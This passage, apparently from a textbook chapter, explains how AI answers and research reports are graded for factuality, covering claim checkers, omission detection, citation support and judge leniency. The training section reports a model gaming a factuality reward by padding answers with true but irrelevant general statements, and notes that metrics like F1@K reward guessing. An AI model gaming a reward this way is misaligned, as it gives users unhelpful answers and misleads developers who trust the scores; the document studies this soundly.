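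In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues introduced a second version of the test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It has the same tasks but new judge models, which they describe as significantly improved. It is now one of four tests that make up an overall score. Another tests whether models can answer short factual questions correctly from memory, without a source. The table shows some of the models' scores on both tests, in per cent.

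| Model | Support from a document | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored about equally when answering from memory, but GPT-5 scored almost twice as high on staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory but lower on staying within a document. A model's accuracy from memory is therefore a poor guide to whether its answers follow a source, so someone choosing a model to summarise documents should also check its score for staying within a document.

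### Finding what an answer leaves out

A grader finds unsupported claims by checking each claim in the answer against the source. To find omissions, it needs a list of points the answer should contain, so that it can check whether each one is there. This task is harder to define because someone must first decide which points matter.

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, compared how well judges detect false findings and missing ones. They had GPT-4.1 introduce one, two or three serious errors of a single type into radiology reports, either by adding false findings or by removing real ones. Judges then compared each altered report with the original and counted the errors. An expert read 100 of the altered reports and found six implausible.

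The judges detected most of the invented findings but undercounted the missing ones whenever a report omitted more than one. For GPT-4.1 mini with three prompts, the rank correlation between the true and reported numbers of errors was 0.87 to 0.91 for invented findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for omissions. Several other judges showed the same pattern.

Part of the shortfall may come from how judges count. If two missing findings came from the same sentence, a judge might report one omission. That would matter for a score based on the number of errors, but less for deciding whether to send a report back. The difference didn't appear in a second dataset, where radiologists had counted real errors. The judges' counts matched the radiologists' about equally well for both types of error, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.59. Planted omissions are a cleaner test because the true number is known, and real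 reports rarely contain just one type of error.

The judges in this experiment had the original report, which listed every finding that the altered version should contain. Graders of research reports usually lack such a reference. But the judges never saw the scans, so they couldn't have noticed a tumour that the original radiologist had missed.

A list of essential points makes the task more explicit. In another part of the FACTS leaderboard, models answer questions about images, and people have listed the facts each answer must include. Each answer gets one verdict on whether it covers these facts and another on whether it contradicts anything known. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on coverage (67.7% against 59.9%) but worse on avoiding contradictions (58.8% against 64.7%), so a single score would hide this difference.

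Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's coverage verdicts with human verdicts. The judge caught 83% of the incomplete answers but wrongly marked 36% of the complete ones as incomplete. With the list, it was too strict about missing content, whereas the radiology judges were too lenient. Anyone using coverage scores should therefore first test their judge on complete answers and on answers with known omissions.

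Deep research reports have no single source from which to draw up such a list. The system chooses its own sources, and a grader that reads only those would not notice that the report omits an important study the system never found.

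## Checking an answer claim by claim

A claim checker grades a long answer by checking its claims one at a time instead of judging the whole answer at once. Most checkers follow a six-step pattern that Min, Krishna and colleagues established in *FActScore* (2023), and a mistake at any step can change the grade. The errors below come from three sources: FActScore; SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024; and Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VERISCORE* (2024), which compares a third checker with the other two.

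1. Split the text into claims. From a passage about Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. They overlap, so the same information counts several times.
2. Make each claim understandable on its own. FActScore skips this step. From a biography of Lanny Flaherty, it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game". Without his name, nobody can check it.
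3. Drop what nobody could check, such as opinions and advice. SAFE kept "I am 1000% better". Its filter also removed some claims that were checkable.
4. Find evidence. Flaherty's biography correctly credited Taylor Hackford with directing The Devil's Advocate. FActScore marked this as unsupported because it looked only at Flaherty's Wikipedia page, and the fact is on the film's page.
5. Give a verdict. An AI system wrote that the pitcher Eric Hacker was his league's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week. A checker that accepts a near match would pass the claim.
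6. Combine the verdicts. If a checker passes ten false claims and fails ten true ones, the errors cancel and the overall percentage comes out exactly right.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose part of its meaning. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without testing whether the victory contributed to the reputation.

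### From biographies to open questions

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports:

$$P = \frac{S}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $N$ is the number of all claims. Min and colleagues split sentences because 40% of those in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They had freelancers check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity's search-based system. All three systems are long obsolete, but the measure is still in use.

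The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but research reports often don't, because scientific papers disagree and one wrong conclusion can matter more than ten wrong dates.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. Their best estimate of ChatGPT's precision was 58.7%, 0.4 points from the human figure of 58.3%. But tossing a coin for each claim would give 50%, which is off by only 8.3 points. Another version, in which ChatGPT itself judged each claim from retrieved passages, was off by 6.8 points, even though it judged individual claims more accurately. Most of its mistakes were marking unsupported claims as supported, so they didn't cancel out. An accurate overall score is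 therefore weak evidence that a checker's individual verdicts are right.

SAFE extended the method beyond biographies. It rewrites each claim to be self-contained, filters out irrelevant ones, and by default runs five Google searches on each of the rest. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers tested it only on FActScore's biographies. Freelancers using Wikipedia, not specialists, labeled the claims in those biographies, so matching their labels is a modest standard.

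Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, used a better standard of comparison. Three annotators with full access to the web checked 786 claims from biographies. SAFE matched the majority verdict on 84.5% of them and FActScore on 70.0%. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, matched it on 89.3%. It cost about 7 cents per answer, compared with 49 cents for SAFE. These annotators weren't specialists either, which hardly matters for a film credit that anyone can look up but would matter much more for a claim about control theory.

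VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state along with details such as the time and place. It uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "his" refer to, then uses the claim itself as a search query. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. But they were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to produce.

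Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims from the search results alone. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted only 9. For the other 135, the evidence was missing or conflicting. VeriScore labels all 144 of these claims unsupported, so the label usually means the search didn't settle the matter, rather than that the claim is false. One unsettled claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The researchers searched at length and found nothing for or against it.

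Researchers still use the method. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore on GPT-5. A stronger model should be better at splitting an answer into claims and judging them, but it can't confirm a claim if the search returns nothing useful.

### Counting supported claims

The utility's report supports two of the five claims in the water answer, so the answer's factual precision is 2/5. Suppose the system adds three restatements of claim (b), saying that 20 of the tested homes exceeded the limit, that 480 did not, and that 96% were within it. The report supports all three, so precision rises to 5/8, even though the answer contains no new information and still includes the unsupported claim about 3,000 pipes.

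This could easily happen in practice. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* found that deep research systems often repeat the same content in several sections with slightly different wording. Judges reading a whole report often missed the repetition, so the researchers had a judge compare paragraphs two at a time. A claim checker would need a similar step to remove duplicates before counting claims.

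Precision also doesn't measure how much an answer contains. Min and colleagues found that Alpaca and Vicuna models of the same size had very similar precision, but Vicuna's biographies had about 51 claims each and Alpaca's about 17. A reader of Vicuna's biographies would therefore get about three times as many correct facts and errors as a reader of Alpaca's.

VeriScore therefore uses F1@K, a measure it took from SAFE. It combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target $K$:

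$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

If no claims are supported, the score is zero. $R_K$ is a kind of recall, but it doesn't measure coverage, because any supported claim counts towards the target even if a good answer doesn't need it.

Suppose $K$ is 64. A short answer with 18 supported and 2 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.90, but its $R_K$ is 18/64, or 0.28, so it scores 0.43. A long answer with 56 supported and 14 unsupported claims has a lower precision, 0.80, but its $R_K$ is 0.875, so it scores 0.84.

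Whether the long answer deserves almost twice the score depends on how much harm unsupported claims do. It has 38 more supported claims than the short answer and 12 more unsupported ones. If each unsupported claim does more harm than about three supported claims do good, the short answer is better. That could easily be true of advice on drug doses, but it probably isn't true of a first overview of a topic, where the reader will check anything important.

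The ranking also depends on $K$. With a target of 18, both answers would have full recall, and the short one would score higher, 0.95 to 0.89. Song and colleagues set $K$ for each type of question to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they tested, which gave targets from 11 to 32. If the other models become wordier, the target rises and the same short answer scores lower.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and can penalise a concise answer. In a 2025 study from Meta, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call $K$ "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

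The incentive to add claims is stronger than it looks. As long as an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{N + K}.$$

While an answer is below the target, adding a claim raises its expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short answer gains from any claim with more than a 21% chance, and even the long answer gains from one with a 45% chance. A developer who selected models by F1@K would therefore favour ones that guess, at least until their answers reached the target.

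### Why precision falls in longer answers

Longer answers also tend to contain a larger share of errors. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now an older model, for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore at five lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

This difference is in the answers themselves, and a fair checker should report it, although Zhao and colleagues call it length bias. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography has nearly five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and more than eight times as many unsupported ones.

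They tested three possible causes:

- Early errors might lead to later ones. The researchers put errors into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong date of birth, and let the model continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1% to 83.0%, but in the rest of the biography it stayed at about 91%.
- The model might become less accurate as the text before each new sentence grows. The researchers asked for 200 words on a person's career after a section of varying length on another topic. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5%.
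- The model might run out of facts it knows well. The researchers compared biographies that spent 400 words on one topic with ones that spent 200 on each of two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with the long sections and 88.3% with the short ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of facts is the main cause. This is plausible, and the other pairs of topics showed similar gains of 2 to 3 points. The test of early errors is weaker, because a wrong birthday has little bearing on the rest of a person's life, whereas a wrong profession might well lead to more mistakes.

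The checker may also account for some of the decline. It counts a claim as an error if neither Wikipedia nor a Google search supports it, and true but obscure details are harder to confirm than well-known ones. If longer biographies contain more obscure details, their measured precision would fall even if every added claim were true. Human labels would help separate the two effects, but Zhao and colleagues used them only to test the checker, not to compare answers of different lengths.

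### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims separately can miss an error in how an answer puts them together. Suppose the water utility tested the homes first and replaced the pipes afterwards. An answer might read: "The utility replaced 300 pipes. Tests of 500 homes found 20 over the limit." Both sentences are supported, but together they suggest that the new pipes didn't solve the problem.

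*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from errors of this kind. Its source material is summaries of 1,303 television scripts and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model rewrote them in the new order as a continuous story. People reviewed 200 of these stories. At each level of difficulty, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original, and at least 98% kept its events intact.

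A checker should give the original summary a higher score than the shuffled one. Zheng and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accurate summary scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing gives 50%, and FActScore running on GPT-4o-mini got 50.5%. The same model got 64.2% when it judged each summary as a whole.

Zheng and colleagues then designed DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and compares the order of the supported events with their order in the source. For $E$ events and $D$ descriptions, the score is

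$$\frac{E}{E+D}\, P_E\, O + \frac{D}{E+D}\, P_D,$$

where $P_E$ and $P_D$ are the factual precision of the events and the descriptions. $O$ is the share of pairs of supported events that are in the right order. If an answer contained only events, all of them supported but 30% of the pairs in the wrong order, it would score 0.7 instead of FActScore's 1.

DoveScore got 65.3%, only about one point better than the judge that read the whole text. On the hardest stories, where shuffling reversed only 5% to 15% of the pairs, it did slightly worse than that judge (57.9% against 58.6%). So checking the order recovered the accuracy lost by splitting the text, but added little more.

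The low scores may be partly due to GPT-4o-mini, which is a small, old model. A stronger model would probably do better when reading a whole text. It would help FActScore less, because the verdict step checks the facts separately, without information about their order. One remedy would be to extract claims that keep the connection between facts, such as "the utility tested the homes after replacing the pipes", which the checker could then find false in the usual way.

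Models wrote all the misleading stories, so MontageLie doesn't show how often real answers mislead like this. But research reports often depend on connections between events, such as a policy coming before a fall in unemployment.

### Reading whole documents

Research reports cause a different problem for the older checkers, because the evidence for a claim is often spread across a long paper. SAFE and VeriScore read search snippets, which rarely contain enough of it. The checker that Huang and colleagues built for DeepFact, called DeepFact-Eval (2026), reads much more:

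1. It reads the entire report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It writes several search queries to find relevant documents.
3. It retrieves the documents and summarises them.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document to find details that the summary left out.
5. It gives a verdict with reasons, or searches again if the evidence is too thin and the budget allows.

DeepFact-Eval judges whole sentences because Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid errors from splitting them imperfectly. They compared it with other checkers on DeepFact's 621 test claims. The checkers ran on GPT-4.1 in every row except the last. The figures are percentages, and those in the last column are estimates derived from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

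| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5 | 63 | about 25 |
| SAFE | 55.9 | 59 | about 20 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1 | 1 | about 75 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4 | 12 | about 25 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2 | 8 | about 20 |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have scored higher than both SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE accepted about as few unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval did with GPT-5, but it also rejected most of the supported claims because it couldn't find the evidence for them. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, accepted nearly every claim on the right topic.

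SAFE's 84.5% on biographies and 55.9% on research reports come from different experiments with different annotators, but the gap is too large to ignore. A checker's results on biographies are not a good basis for choosing one for reports.

DeepFact-Eval was used to help revise these labels, so its results on two older datasets are better evidence of its accuracy. It matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench. Huang and colleagues then reviewed the cases where the checker and the label differed, and raised these figures to 94.7% and 93.0%. Because they didn't review the cases where the two agreed, the figures could only rise, so the original ones are safer to use.

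The extra reading is expensive. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or about $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%. GPT-Researcher cost nearly as much as the grouped version, at $0.18 per claim, and was less accurate.

### How developers test their own checkers

AI developers often build the checkers that grade their own systems, so the quality of their tests matters. Several of the DeepFact researchers work at Amazon. They planted errors and published the reasons for each label, so others can dispute the results.

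*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, whose authors include researchers at Alibaba, describes a less demanding test. Three experts scored 120 reports by Alibaba's Qwen system, and the team revised the judge's prompts until its scores were close to the experts'. On factuality, the judge's final scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.29 points on a scale two points wide. The team measured this difference on the same 120 reports it had used to revise the prompts, so the judge would probably match experts less closely on new ones.

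The test also compared average scores for whole reports, so opposite mistakes could cancel, as in FActScore's totals. All the reports came from Qwen, so the test couldn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on other systems. The team then used the judge to compare Qwen with three other systems. Qwen had the highest average factuality score, 0.55, and the others scored between 0.42 and 0.49. These gaps are smaller than the judge's typical error on a single report, and averaging over 100 reports per system wouldn't remove any tendency to favour one system's writing style.

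A stronger test would compare individual verdicts on reports that the developer hadn't used to adjust the checker, and would include reports from every system in the ranking.

### Training on factuality scores

When developers reward a model for factual precision, they also reward it for saying less. An answer with only one claim has a precision of 100% if that claim is correct, and writing 50 claims without a mistake is much harder.

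Chen and colleagues at Meta had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write ten answers to each question, then trained it on the answer with the highest precision according to VeriScore. Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

Training on pairs of answers that were similar in length but differed in precision raised precision to 67.8% and kept the answers detailed, with 25.7 supported claims on average. But the answers became less helpful. When GPT-4o compared them with the original model's answers, they won only 37.8% of the time.

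Finally, they used reinforcement learning. This required a faster checker, so they rebuilt VeriScore to take under 5 seconds per answer instead of about 2 minutes. The reward for a correctly formatted answer was

$$\frac{S}{N+1} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu B,$$

where $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the new answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and relevance count. The table shows the results for different rewards. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4o found the answers as good as the original model's.

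| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

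The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores and the least helpful answers. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A claim checker and F1@K would both score this answer highly because they count supported claims regardless of relevance.

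Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the answers this time, perhaps partly because of the "+1" in the first term. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means a single supported claim scores only 0.5, while 30 out of 30 score 0.97. A model therefore gains little by cutting its answer to one safe sentence.

At the lower weight, the detail term adds only about 0.002 to the reward for going from 30 to 38 supported claims, which seems too little to explain such a large change in the answers. Some of the difference between those two rows may be variation between training runs.

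Adding the relevance term fixed most of the problem. Chen and colleagues chose the version that combined precision and relevance as their main model. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the original model, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a reward for general quality, but it penalises excessive length, whereas the detail term in Meta's formula encourages longer answers.

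It is less clear how much more truthful the Meta model became. Chen and colleagues ran the checker on different underlying models in training and in the final test, so the Meta model is less likely to have learned the quirks of one particular checker model. But both versions of the checker follow VeriScore's procedure, which treats a claim it can't confirm the same as a false one. A model trained with this procedure can score higher by avoiding false claims, but also by replacing specific facts with general ones that are easy to find online.

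Human checkers could tell these apart, but the study didn't use any. Chen and colleagues say human checks were too expensive, citing FActScore's figure of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from the model before training and 100 after would cost $800.

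## Checking whether citations support the claims

A checker that searches the web has to find its own evidence. When an answer cites its sources, a grader can go straight to the documents that supposedly back each claim. It can ask four questions about a citation:

- Does the cited work exist?
- Can a reader open it?
- Does it support the claim?
- Is it a trustworthy source?

Suppose the water answer cites a local blog for its claim that the utility replaced 3,000 pipes. The page opens and gives that figure, but the blog is a poor source because the utility itself reported 300. If the answer cited the utility's report instead, the source would be trustworthy but wouldn't support the claim.

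### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite works that nobody wrote. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well programs catch faulty references. One test set mixes 3,586 genuine references with 2,500 that the team made faulty by changing titles, authors, venues, years or identifiers. The other has 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which the team found to be faulty.

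The team labels a reference "fake" if the paper is invented, or if it is real but listed with the wrong author or venue. Readers could often still find the real papers, so the share of references labelled fake overstates how many are invented.

The table shows the percentage of faulty references each checker caught and the percentage of genuine ones it wrongly flagged. GPTZero is a commercial detection service.

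| Checker | Altered set: faulty caught | Altered set: genuine flagged | Real manuscripts: faulty caught | Real manuscripts: genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 0 | 78 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 94 | 75 | 26 |
| GPTZero | 72 | 17 | 72 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 14 | 75 | 14 |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97 | 4 | 95 | 5 |

Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references resemble real mistakes because GPTZero caught the same share of each. But that comparison covers one tool and only the faulty references. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in the altered set but nearly half of those from real manuscripts, where entries are often incomplete or oddly formatted. The altered set is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many false alarms a checker will raise in practice.

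CiteAudit's checker searches the web for each reference, then turns to scholarly databases if the results are inconclusive. The team observed that general-purpose models didn't reliably search even when told to. The same researchers built the checker and the test, so an outside comparison would be useful.

Even the best checker would give mostly false warnings on a typical reference list. If one reference in 100 is faulty, the checker would nearly always catch it, but would also flag about five genuine ones. It would still be useful, because a person can look up six references much faster than 100.

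### Sources that a grader can't open

Even if a cited page exists, it may be behind a paywall, change after the system has read it, or load differently for a program than for a person. Graders deal with this in different ways. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) downloads each cited page again. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the text that the research system retrieved, taken from its log, and discards any web address that isn't in the log. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of computer science questions, relies on excerpts that the research systems supply. The benchmark's judge can award half credit if a system gives only a source's title.

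Checking a claim against text from the system's log shows whether the system had support for the claim when it wrote the report, but not whether a reader can confirm it today. An excerpt can also mislead by leaving out necessary context. Hirsch and colleagues found this problem in 3.8% of the excerpts they tested from one research system and 6.4% of those from another.

### Citation recall and citation precision

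Most graders summarise support with citation recall and citation precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all claims}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

Suppose a report makes ten claims and attaches 12 citations to them. The sources fully support six claims, partly support two and don't support the other two, so citation recall is 0.6. A judge that counted partial support as full would score recall at 0.8. If nine of the 12 citations support their claims, citation precision is 0.75.

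Citation recall is the share of a report's claims that its citations fully support, so despite its name, it doesn't measure what the report leaves out. Deleting the four claims without full support would raise recall to 1. Deleting only the three bad citations would raise precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged.

Partial support can also count towards precision but not recall. In ScholarQA-CS2, a citation counts towards precision if it supports any part of the claim. Suppose an answer says that the utility "tested 500 homes and replaced 3,000 pipes", and cites the utility's report, which supports only part of that claim. The citation has a precision of 1, but the claim adds nothing to recall.

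Citation precision also depends on how the results are averaged. If one claim has a single good citation and another has four, of which two are good, pooling all five citations gives a precision of 0.6. ScholarQA-CS2 instead calculates precision for each claim and averages the results, which gives 0.75. This second method reduces the penalty for piling irrelevant citations onto one claim.

### Sentences without a citation

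Writers often use one citation at the end of a passage to cover several sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) prints a sample answer about sport and society in which four of the 13 sentences have no citation. Two of the four discuss unequal access to sport, and the citation in the next sentence, on the same topic, may be meant to cover all three.

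TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2024 edition of this track counted a sentence without a citation as unsupported. By that rule, the sample answer's citation recall could be at most 9/13, or 0.69, even if every source fully supported its sentence.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lenient version of citation recall, called claim coverage, which accepts a sentence if sources cited in it or in nearby sentences support all of it. This suits the way people write, but the more nearby sentences are included, the harder it is for a reader to know which source to open. It can also give credit for a source that the writer never meant for that sentence.

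ReportBench grades uncited statements differently, by whether they are true rather than whether the report supports them. It removes common knowledge, has two Gemini models with web access each check every remaining statement three times, and takes the majority verdict. The two models are closely related, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

In tests from July 2025, reports from OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 88.2 cited statements, of which 78.9% matched their sources. They also averaged 38.9 uncited statements, and the vote passed 95.8% of those. From these averages, one can calculate three very different scores for the same reports:

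- 79% of the cited statements matched their sources.
- About 55% of all the statements had a citation that supported them.
- About 84% of all the statements passed one test or the other.

The uncited statements look more reliable than the cited ones only because they were tested differently. A cited statement can be true and still fail because the writer attached the wrong source.

### How lenient judges are about support

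A reported support rate also depends on how strict the judge is. In a follow-up to their main experiments, Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers in language processing and AI assess 80 claims from research reports. The researchers saw the same claims and excerpts as the ScholarQA-CS2 judge. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected.

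These figures imply that the judge rates claims as supported far too often. Its ratings differed from the researchers' on 31% of the claims. It rated about 26% of all claims as better supported than the researchers did and about 5% as less supported, so its support rate was about 22 percentage points higher than theirs. If the judge's ratings gave a citation recall of 80%, the researchers' ratings would give about 58%.

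With only 80 claims, the true gap could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 33 points. One system, Elicit, caused much of the disagreement because the researchers often found its claims confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on claims and 81% on citations. If the judge was still the more lenient one in 85% of the remaining disagreements, the gap would be about 17 points.

The judge's leniency matters only for claims that lack full support. A report with few such claims would have a smaller gap, so it would be wrong to subtract 22 points from every score. But a reader should probably treat a high citation recall from a judge like this one as an upper estimate.

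Hwang and colleagues say agreement increased because the experts checked the same claims, whereas earlier they had chosen their own. But the two sets of results are only loosely comparable. The earlier figures, such as 63.3% for citation recall among near-experts, measured agreement on which of two reports had better citations, with ties allowed. The follow-up measured agreement on yes-or-no verdicts about single claims, where chance agreement is usually higher.

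### Labelling from scratch or correcting a model

The TREC track provides much more data on the same problem. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 10,907 pairs of a sentence and a passage it cited. The answers came from 45 submissions on 36 topics. Each pair received a label of full, partial or no support.

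On 22 topics, the assessors labeled pairs from scratch. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could correct it. They agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of pairs when working from scratch and 72% when correcting its labels. Based on how often the assessors and GPT-4o used each label, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.33 and 0.57.

| Label (% of pairs) | Assessor, from scratch | GPT-4o, same pairs | Assessor, correcting | GPT-4o, same pairs |
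|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 49.1 |
| Partial support | 24.5 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 31.9 |
| No support | 34.7 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 19.0 |

GPT-4o was again more lenient, mostly because it found partial support where the assessors found none. The track gives 1 point for full support and half a point for partial support. For pairs from the first 22 topics, the assessors' scores averaged 0.53 and GPT-4o's averaged 0.64.

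Agreement may have risen from 56% to 72% because the model's label drew assessors' attention to something they would have missed, or because they accepted it to save effort. The topics also differed between the two conditions. The rise therefore doesn't show that seeing a model's label makes people more accurate. The assessors changed 28% of the labels, so they didn't simply defer to the model. But a developer who measures a judge against labels that people made by correcting that judge's output will overestimate its agreement with independent readers.

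The human labels contain mistakes too. One answer said Taylor Swift's age difference with Jake Gyllenhaal contributed to their breakup, and that her relationships with peers such as Joe Jonas were easier. The excerpt that Thakur and colleagues print from the cited passage doesn't mention Jonas, yet the assessor labeled the claim as fully supported and GPT-4o labeled it as partially supported. The assessor labeled another sentence, which said she had become less naive, as unsupported, even though the passage says the same thing.

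Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 pairs to see whether GPT-4o or the original assessors were right more often. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both values are low, as expected if GPT-4o and the original assessors had disagreed on most of these pairs. The result casts doubt on the assessors' labels as a standard, but it rests on one person's judgment.

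GPT-4o was much better at ranking systems than at labelling single pairs. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of over 0.79 with the assessors' ranking. If there were no ties, the two rankings would put about 90% of pairs of systems in the same order.

To save money, the track assessed only the first passage cited for each sentence, although systems could cite up to 20. A system could therefore add 19 irrelevant citations after a good one without losing points for citation precision, which is supposed to penalise unnecessary citations. The 2025 edition still checked sentences against their sources but replaced short search queries with questions of several sentences. Answers could be no longer than 400 words, far shorter than a research report.

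### Missing support and contradicted claims

Automated graders seem to be worse at detecting claims that a source doesn't mention than claims that it contradicts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this with the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to say what a case decided. They had a language model write 3,396 such notes for 85 decisions from New York's highest court. Some notes were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and others added something that the decision didn't mention.

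Seven models read each full decision and labelled the notes. On average, they accepted 15.4% of the notes with missing support but only 4.3% of those that contradicted the decision. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for much of this gap, because it accepted 48.8% of the notes with missing support. The other six models averaged 9.9% and 4.3%, so as a group they had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

The models most often mislabelled notes that mentioned a relevant precedent the decision never cited. They labelled only 72% of these notes correctly, compared with 97% of notes that changed the conditions of a ruling. Among the contradictions, they had the most trouble with notes that attributed a dissenting judge's view to the majority, or the majority's view to a dissenting judge.

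Some of the apparent mistakes are debatable. In one case, the decision says that a defendant violated a particular section of the traffic law but doesn't describe the offence. The note correctly describes it as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. Demir and Canbaz label the note unsupported because that description isn't in the decision, but a lawyer might reasonably call it supported. A grader needs a rule for how much a reader may add to the source, whether that is background knowledge, as here, or arithmetic, as in claim (b) of the water answer, where the reader has to divide 20 by 500.

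Demir and Canbaz do not report that legal experts checked the labels. Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 97% accuracy, but it might have an advantage over the other models because it also extracted the real notes used as examples and apparently wrote the test notes.

Citations in medical answers often fail to support the claims, even when nobody has planted an error. SourceCheckup, an automated checker described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, found that 50% to 90% of answers from the models it tested weren't fully supported by their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers weren't fully supported. If unsupported statements were spread randomly, only about 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, so they probably cluster in particular answers. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

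### Where a research system loses its sources

A developer can't work out what went wrong from a low citation recall score alone. Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can go missing at any stage.

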